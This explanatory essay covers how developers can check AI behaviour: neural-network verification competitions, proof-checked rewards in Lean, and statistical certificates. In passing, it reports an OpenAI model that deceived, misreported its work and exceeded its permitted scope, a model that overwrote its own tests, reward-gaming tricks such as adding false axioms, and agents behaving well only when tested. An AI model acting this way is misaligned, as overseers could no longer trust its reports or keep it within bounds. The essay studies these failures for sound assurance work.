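Two reports from 2026 give different impressions of how well developers can train the behaviour they want. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the work of alignment researchers. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities. They targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules).

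In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that the agents found effective methods for all ten. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the agents' methods and 68 with the researchers'. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results.

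These results count against the view that training only teaches a model to pass the tests it trains on. But people had already identified and measured all ten failures, which is why the paper's title calls them "well-characterized". The researchers were like someone who knows that the coin's location matters and can add levels with the coin in different places. Their further tests checked whether the repairs carried over to new settings, but did not look for failures nobody had yet described.

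A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions. But it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

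OpenAI had not identified the cause of the model's deceptive behaviour when it announced the decision to cancel the release. Training may have rewarded finished tasks too generously and penalised unauthorised steps too rarely, in which case the model did what its reward favoured. Or the reward may have been right in the training tasks, but the model may have learned a rule about permission that failed in new ones. A better reward would address the first problem, but the second would also need more varied training. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, investigate, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

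OpenAI's tests this time measured the relevant behaviour, unlike its evaluations before the GPT-4o update, and the company acted on the results before release. This is evidence that developers can detect some failures in time, but weak evidence that they can prevent them. OpenAI wanted an agent that reported honestly and stayed within its authority, and the new model did worse on both than the previous model.

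## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Tests like the ones OpenAI ran on GPT-6.1 Astra sample a model's behaviour, so they can miss a failure in a situation nobody tried. A proof could cover every input in a stated range. A trained network computes its output from the input and its fixed weights by arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights can try to prove what it will do across that range, regardless of how it was trained.

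Suppose the coding agent speeds up a database by replacing its index with a small neural network that takes a record's key and predicts where the record sits. The database then searches a short stretch around the prediction. If the record lies outside that stretch, the database will wrongly report it missing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that include such networks, called learned indexes. The property to prove is that for every key in one given interval, the network's prediction falls within another given interval.

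### A proof by hand

Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies this function. Here is a network with one input x, two neurons and an output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The company wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method carries the interval through the network one step at a time:

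1. x is between −1 and 1, so h₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. −x is also between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. y is the sum of the two, so it is between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The method loses precision because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, although h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ reaches 1 only at x = −1.

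Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Sloping lines can also tighten the bound. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. But the lines leave some slack, since at x = 0 they allow each neuron an output of 0.5 when both outputs are 0. In a deeper network, this slack carries into later layers, which add more, so a verifier may still have to split. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine linear bounds with splitting and run both on graphics processors.

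### Why the cases multiply

A verifier has to split a neuron only if the neuron's input can be either positive or negative. ReLU(x + 2) needs no splitting here, because x + 2 is always at least 1. If n neurons need splitting, there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Good methods skip most of these cases, but probably no method can always do so. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

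A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. A well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, starts with a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

then outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one neuron per clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when every clause holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always quickly tell whether both totals can be 0 would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

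The competition uses 100 networks based on this idea, with up to 100 variables. Four tools gave the right answer for every network within the time limit, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of values. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and randomly generated formulas may be much easier.

Katz and colleagues' own solver also avoids most splitting. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. The solver temporarily lets the recorded input and output of a ReLU disagree, repairs the disagreements as it goes, and splits a neuron only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that splitting is often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype's networks have 300 neurons each, making them about ten times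 larger than the networks earlier methods could handle.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 46 properties in under three seconds.

How hard a property is to prove depends partly on how the network represents its function. Another benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons that could be either active or inactive across the inputs being checked. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds.

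### What the tools could prove in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice is suitable for a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 | 2 minutes |
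| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings stay close to the grid's limits | 68 of 69 | 10 minutes |
| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 of 194 | 2 minutes |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
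| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels doesn't change the label | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 case. Some of those cases change only one pixel, so most neurons probably don't need splitting. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and because they use curved functions that two straight pieces cannot describe exactly.

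The networks in the transformer benchmark are small for this reason. Each has only two or three layers and uses another standard component in place of layer normalisation. The benchmark also excludes images for which a simple method could prove the property or an attack could find a counterexample, so 123 of 200 is a score on the harder cases.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties. Its perfect score is weak evidence that they all hold, because the competition penalises a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

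The same two transformers appeared in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Language models are far larger. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that learned to overwrite its own tests, has about 4 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers. The gold reward model that Aouad and colleagues used has 70 billion, about 900,000 times as many as that transformer. *ZonoGPT*, a paper by developers of NeuralSAT, one of the competing tools, is about extending such methods towards large GPT models.

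Most of the image properties are also local, so a proof that small changes to one photograph do not change its label gives no guarantee about any other photograph. Researchers can prove properties that hold for all possible inputs, but mainly for networks with few input variables. In one benchmark, the task is to show that a safety condition for a control system holds in every state. Three tools settled all 12 cases, on networks with two to six input variables and at most about 4,000 parameters.

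Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. To catch tools that claim false proofs, one benchmark hides counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Even α,β-CROWN received a penalty on it. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months, received no penalties in the main track and came second overall. Many of these tools return only a verdict, whereas the Lean kernel checks a proof line by line. The competition's organisers want to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

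Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. If an output lies extremely close to a limit, rounding could make the running network violate a property that a verifier proved for the exact version.

### Properties that nobody can state in numbers

Every property in the competition relates a set of input numbers to a set of output numbers. Other properties that people care about, such as whether a coding agent reports its work honestly, are much harder to state in that form.

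The competition's safeNLP benchmark comes closest. Part of it concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Its designers generated variants of such questions by changing characters, words and phrasing. A language model turned each variant into numbers, which the benchmark represents as a point with 30 coordinates. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all the variants of a question. The task is to prove that a small network recognises every point in the box as that kind of question. The benchmark has 1,080 cases, including similar ones for medical questions. α,β-CROWN settled them all, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

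A proof here covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers. A new phrasing might fall outside the box, and some of the counterexamples may be points that no actual sentence would produce. Even if a chatbot recognises the question, it could still give a false answer.

Deception is harder to define than a set of questions. Suppose the coding agent reports "All tests passed" when one test failed. It may have misread the log, or it may have read the log correctly and intended to deceive the engineers. The input and output are the same in both cases, so a property of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. The difference would have to lie in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A proof would need a formula for deriving the agent's beliefs and intentions from those numbers, and researchers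 have not agreed on one.

Goals raise the same problem. An engineer can state precisely that a network's output is at most 1.5, but there is no agreed way to express "this network pursues faster programs" as a statement about its weights. Without such a statement, a verifier has nothing to check, even with unlimited computing time.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young therefore proposes safety limits that physical devices enforce regardless of the software's state. These limits don't require interpreting the network, but they can more easily stop an agent from using too much power than from giving a misleading report.

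### Proofs built from explanations

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs about the performance of small transformers trained on a toy task, picking the largest of K numbers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write a verifier program V(θ, E) that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights θ and an explanation E. Because the bound has to hold for the actual weights, a poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long calculation rather than a false guarantee. The quality of the bound therefore also measures how faithful the explanation is.

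Suppose the network takes sequences of K numbers, each from 0 to 63. When K is 4, running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences gives its exact accuracy. When K is 10, this would take more than 10¹⁸ runs. Suppose the explanation is that the network gives most attention to the largest number and then copies it. In a simplified version of the proof, the verifier checks that the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs receives enough extra attention, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes a few thousand checks.

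The saving comes with a weaker guarantee, because the verifier has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 parts of the network each shift a score by up to 0.01 in ways that the explanation does not predict. If the shifts are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for all of them moving the score in the same direction, for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, but the result would no longer be a proof of the same kind.

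They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. However, their transformers had only one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing substantially new about the networks from the proofs.

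This method connects a network's internal workings to a theorem about its behaviour, but the theorem is still about accuracy. For the coding agent, someone would first have to define what counts as a correct patch for every task. An explanation might include the claim that one part of the agent tracks whether a test has failed. The verifier could use that claim to shorten a proof, but the proof would not establish that the part amounts to a belief.

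### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem, from computability theory, sets another limit. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever output the command that deletes the customer database. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off, then outputs the command. The new program outputs the command only if P finishes, so such a checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

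The theorem places no such limit on a single pass through a neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of operations. A network with five 32-bit inputs has at most 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, so trying them all would settle any question about its output. No computer could try that many, but the problem is still decidable. Undecidability becomes relevant for an agent that can run indefinitely with unlimited storage.

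People can still prove things about particular programs, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved it correct because they could examine its structure and build a proof around that structure.

Nayebi applies the halting argument to corrigibility and shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, possibly one modified by an attacker, will remain corrigible forever. Nayebi describes the proof as a simple reduction that other researchers may already have known.

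Nayebi proves that a randomised procedure can certify safety over a limited horizon in polynomial time, provided the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The procedure can show whether a violation occurred without exposing the model's internals or the users' data. Nayebi compares a practical horizon to current adversarial testing, which covers thousands of tokens, and recommends repeating the check.

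This result does not cover every possible input. A fast procedure that did would also solve the NP-complete problem that Katz and colleagues identified, and most computer scientists doubt that even a randomised procedure can solve that problem quickly. The certificate is therefore better understood as an audit of the agent's behaviour under given conditions. If the company audits its coding agent for 5,000 tokens at a time, each audit covers only those 5,000 tokens.

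### Building systems to be provable

Omohundro, who proposed the provably safe DNA synthesis machines with Tegmark, replies that engineers can design a system from the start so that they can prove it safe, and so don't need to verify arbitrary software. For example, they can make every run stop after a fixed number of steps, so they don't have to work out whether it will finish. Programmers already do something similar when they give a loop a counter that can only decrease.

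This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, but it works less well for a trained network because nobody designs the weights. Developers can still make proofs easier through the choices they control.

The choice of architecture affects how quickly a network can be verified. The competition includes two-level lattice networks, whose special structure allows fast verification, and several tools settled all 32 cases. But these networks have only two inputs. A company that restricted its coding agent to easily verified architectures would probably make the agent much less useful.

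Developers can also train for provability. In certified training, the objective includes bounds like the ones in the two-neuron example, so training favours weights that keep the bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues report figures for some of the best image classifiers trained this way. These two use the same architecture and the same set of photographs, CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to each pixel | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images proved safe from such changes |
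|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Training for changes four times as large lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 26 percentage points. Making the first network wider raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4 per cent, but the share of images with a proof fell to 60.3 per cent. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of images, up from 6.6 per cent.

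Developers accept these drawbacks to get a guarantee about small changes to pixels. They cannot yet use the same method to train for honesty, because the objective would need a formula for deception that a verifier could compute bounds on.

The other option is to prove nothing about the network and check only what it produces, as a gatekeeper does. Omohundro focuses on making software, cryptography and hardware that can withstand attacks by AI, with an untrusted AI supplying a proof along with each design. This approach works only for tasks where the company can say precisely what the design must do.

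## Partial guarantees from proof checkers and statistical tests

A company that cannot prove anything about its coding agent's weights can still check what the agent does. It can require a machine-checked proof with every program, or test the agent on a large random sample of requirements. Neither method requires examining the network's internals, so both work for models of any size.

### Rewarding only valid proofs

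Suppose the company writes a statement P in Lean, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts its proof of P and 0 otherwise. ARIA expects this kind of feedback to be much harder to hack than unit tests, because a proof has to cover every case. If P states exactly what the company wants, the reward matches the intended objective.

The company still has to control what counts as a proof. An agent that can edit the whole file might weaken P, leave a placeholder where the proof should be, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. It could prove anything from the axiom 0 = 1. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how EasyProver, a proving system from Amazon Web Services, blocks these tricks. EasyProver freezes the file up to the end of the statement, rejects placeholders and allows only axioms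 on an approved list. A separate program checks the finished file and ignores the agent's report of success. The company then has to trust the statement, the approved axioms and the kernel.

EasyProver can also settle a task by proving that P is false, in which case the company knows that its statement or its program needs correcting. If an attempt fails, the company learns nothing about P. When Ganguly and colleagues generate new tasks, a separate agent writes each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't choose an easy statement. They suggest using the outcomes as rewards for reinforcement learning but did not train a model on them.

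### How often agents succeed

Agents have become much better at writing these proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collected 189 programming problems in Lean. The best general-purpose model they tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of them in one attempt but a valid proof for only 4.9 per cent. In *P³* (2026), agents received the specification and planned the program and its proof together. With Claude Opus 4.7, they produced both for 74.6 per cent of the problems. EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training, settled all 189 by proof or refutation.

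CLEVER, a benchmark that Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) built from 161 problems, asks for more. The model reads a description in English, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reran it with newer agents. VeriContest has 1,007 problems in the programming language Rust, and Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report on its proof task:

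| Benchmark | First reported result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, proofs | 4.9% (o3) | All 189 settled by proof or refutation (EasyProver) |
| CLEVER, all four steps | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| VeriContest, proofs | 13.95% (GPT-5.5) | All 1,007 problems (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The results in the two columns were obtained under different conditions. The first results for VERINA and VeriContest came from one attempt, and CLEVER's came from ten minutes per problem, while the later agents could run Lean and revise their work. The company that makes the verifier reported the last result, and its agents wrote proofs in Lean instead of Verus, the benchmark's intended language. But when the same researchers used Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

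Older figures now understate what agents can do. The 27 per cent success rate in Lean that ARIA cited comes from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025). *A benchmark for vericoding* also reports 44 per cent in Verus. It counts a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 18 per cent of the Lean tasks.

Proofs have also become cheap. On VeriContest, a proof took Claude Opus 5.5 a median of 3.4 minutes and cost a median of $1.20.

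Ganguly and colleagues generated new, harder tasks by having an agent solve programming problems in Rust and then translating the solutions into Lean. The translated programs use fixed-size machine integers, so a proof may have to show that no intermediate sum can overflow, even when the mathematics is trivial. EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000 statements when given 30 minutes for each.

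### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

One of the VERINA problems is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. Its specification has three parts:

1. The result is one element shorter than the original.
2. Every element before position k stays the same.
3. Every later element moves one place to the left.

Removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. If the author forgot the third part of the specification, a program that returned [1, 2, 0, 0] would also meet it, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of that even though the program would be useless.

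Errors like this are common even in carefully written specifications. CLEVER reports an average of 25 minutes spent writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it. It aimed to avoid the flaws of an earlier benchmark, in which a program that always returned zero could pass. Yet Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all.

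Some of the errors make a specification too strong. In 15 cases, the specification uses "P and Q" instead of the intended "if P, then Q". Suppose a specification is meant to require that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. Written with "and", it also requires the list to be non-empty, which no program can ensure when given an empty list. An agent then wastes effort on an impossible proof, but nobody receives a false assurance. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because a wrong program can satisfy it.

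Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications, respectively, and did so more often when the error made the specification weaker. Attempting these proofs therefore exposed only about half of the flawed specifications.

Comparing specifications worked better. When an agent wrote its own specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference, the attempt revealed most of the errors. A company could do the same by commissioning two specifications independently. But the two authors might misread the description in the same way, or choose different readings that are both reasonable, as happened with 13 CLEVER problems. The test for equivalence can also be empty. CLEVER treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

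f meets P on every input ⇔ f meets Q on every input.

If no program can meet either specification, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so it holds regardless of what the two specifications require. Claude proved two such equivalences.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful results on their benchmark. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. In those cases, the models' solutions legitimately met the specifications as written, but the specifications did not describe the tasks the researchers intended.

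Each problem in VeriContest's main set comes with examples for testing its specification: correct input–output pairs, which the specification should accept, and altered pairs, which it should reject. Serbanuta and colleagues tested 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications this way. An AI agent reviewed the rest, or a sample of them, and found no errors. In one group of 134, it reviewed only 20. Even if the agent never misses an error, 20 clean reviews show with 95 per cent confidence only that at most 17 of the 134 are wrong. Although the proofs cover every input, the evidence that the specifications are correct comes from a finite number of tests and reviews.

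Mathematicians also have to work out what a formal proof leaves them to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. When a result has a Lean proof, a reader mainly has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match what the manuscript claims, instead of checking every step as they would without one.

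### What the proof settles for the faster program

For the company that wants a faster program, the old program f can serve as the specification. Nobody has to describe what it should do. The company can replace the test suite in the original reward with a proof:

R(f′) = t(f) / t(f′) if the kernel accepts a proof that f′(x) = f(x) for every x, and 0 otherwise.

The program that stored a thousand test answers now scores 0. But suppose the agent stores the answers for the inputs in the timed workload and runs the old code on all others. This version gives the right answer for every input, so the agent can prove it equal to f. It also scores very well on the timed workload, but users with other inputs gain nothing. Requiring a proof prevents the agent from hacking the reward with wrong answers, but the measured speed is still only a proxy for the speed users get. The company has to time the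 program on inputs the agent could not predict.

The proof also preserves the old program's mistakes. One VeriContest problem asks for a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result is too large to fit. Reversing 1,534,236,469 gives 9,646,324,351, which does not fit, so the right answer is 0. If the old program ignored overflow, it might return 1,056,389,759, which is what remains after dropping the bits that don't fit. The new program would have to return the same wrong number to pass, and an agent that fixed the bug would lose its reward. A separate specification of digit reversal would expose the bug, but that specification could contain the kind of mistake made in CLEVER.

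| Possible failure | Does the proof rule it out? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on inputs no test covers | Yes | A faithful translation into Lean |
| Stored answers for the timed inputs only | No | Timing on fresh inputs |
| A bug copied from the old program | No | A separate specification |
| Orders lost when two requests arrive together | No | A model that includes simultaneous requests |
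| Source code copied somewhere it should not be | No | Limits on what the agent can access |

The guarantee in the first row depends on the translation from Rust to Lean because the theorem is about the Lean version. Serbanuta and colleagues compared 105 of their translated programs with the Rust originals on 19,555 test cases and found no differences. This is good evidence that those programs were translated correctly, but it doesn't prove it.

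For this task, the remaining gaps are narrow enough to list, and the company can address most of them separately. It has much less evidence about whether the agent reports its work honestly or respects the limits of its authority, because it can't write those properties as an equation between programs.

### Sampling requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a statistical guarantee for objectives like these. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends a standard theory of learning from examples, in which PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Instead of one score for everything the company wants, it uses a large collection of requirements, each a triple (ℓ, D, τ):

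- The loss ℓ scores the system's behaviour on one example from 0 to 1, with higher scores being worse.
- The distribution D determines which examples to test.
- The threshold τ is the highest acceptable average loss.

The company might include these three requirements, among thousands:

| Requirement | Loss is 1 if | Examples | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report failures | The report hides a failed test | Tasks in which a test fails | 0.02 |
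| Keep orders safe | The patch loses an order | Programs that handle simultaneous requests | 0.01 |
| Make programs faster | The speedup is below 1.25 | Ordinary projects | 0.40 |

A rare situation, such as the one CoinRun level in 1,000 with the coin somewhere else, has little effect on an overall average. Here each requirement is measured on its own examples, so an agent that lies about every failed test has a loss of 1 on the first requirement, however rarely tests fail, and no gain in speed can make up for it. The agent also gets no extra credit for doing better than the threshold.

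Let T be the probability distribution from which the company draws requirements. The aim is to minimize the chance of drawing a violated requirement.

### A certificate from 21,000 examples

Suppose the company wants 95 per cent confidence that its agent violates at most 1 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1. A theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gives a procedure. Write ε for the share of requirements (0.01), γ for the margin (0.1) and δ for the permitted chance of a mistake (0.05). The company draws n requirements from T and k fresh examples for each, where

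n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε = 599.1, rounded up to 600, and k = ln 2/(2γ²) = 34.7, rounded up to 35.

It accepts the agent only if the average loss is within the threshold on all 600 requirements. That takes 600 × 35 = 21,000 examples. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a requirement that the agent violates by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, the chance that 35 examples make it look acceptable is at most e^(−2 × 35 × 0.01), or just under 50 per cent.
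2. If the agent violates more than 1 per cent of requirements this badly, each random requirement therefore has a chance of at least 0.01 × 0.503, or about 0.005, of exposing it.
3. The chance that all 600 miss is at most e^(−600 × 0.00503), or 4.9 per cent.

The tests of individual requirements can be unreliable because the company runs so many of them. The theorem also makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or size. The cost depends mostly on the margin:

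| Confidence | Share of requirements | Margin | Requirements | Examples for each | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 922 | 35 | 32,270 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5,992 | 35 | 209,720 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.01 | 600 | 3,466 | 2,079,600 |

A margin of 0.1 is large for a serious requirement. An agent that hides 12 per cent of failed tests exceeds the threshold of 0.02 by 0.1, so this would not count as a violation under the certificate.

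The test can also reject good agents. With a threshold of 0.02, one hidden failure in 35 examples is enough to fail an agent. An agent that hides 1 per cent of failures meets the requirement, but it passes a 35-example test only 70 per cent of the time. It would have an even chance of passing 600 such requirements only if it failed on no more than about one example in 30,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite a precedent, the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019. Developers using it specify constraints on a system's behaviour, choose a candidate system, and test it on independent data to obtain a statistical guarantee against violating the constraints. Aligned-PAC also accounts for uncertainty about the requirements, because the company tests only a sample of those it cares about.

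### What the certificate leaves open

The guarantee is relative to T, which somebody has to construct. If T contains a thousand variations of a speed requirement and nothing about customers' passwords, an agent that leaks passwords can pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it may miss the same things as the system under test. The weights matter too. If T contains 10,000 equally likely requirements, the agent can badly violate 100 of them and still be certified, and "never delete the customer database" could be one of the 100. The company would do better to enforce a requirement like that directly, for example with a shield.

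The examples must also resemble real use. An agent that recognises a test could meet all 600 requirements during it and violate them afterwards.

Confidence of 95 per cent means that an agent worse than the stated limit passes at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be within the limit, since that also depends on how many bad agents the company tests. If it tests 20 bad versions, each on fresh requirements, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, the company could allow each version a risk of 0.25 per cent, which takes 1,199 requirements per version.

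Reusing the same requirements after studying the failures and retraining the agent is worse, because a pass may only show that the agent has learned those tests. The theorem requires the company to stop changing the agent before drawing the requirements, so any later change calls for a new sample of requirements.

The certificate also doesn't give the company a way to train an agent that will pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose proxy-boosting, which trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to requirements that earlier models violated. The final system picks one of the models at random for each task. They prove that its average loss meets every training requirement, provided that some single model could meet them all by some margin and that each round produces a model close enough to the best one for that round's weights. For 600 requirements, a 5 per cent chance of failure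 and an improvement of 0.1 per round, the theorem requires about 30,000 rounds, each of which trains a model.

Even then, the theorem covers only the requirements used in training. The main question the paper leaves open is how many requirements an agent must learn from before it also meets requirements it wasn't trained on. Existing theory gives very loose answers even to the simpler question of why neural networks do well on new examples of a single task.
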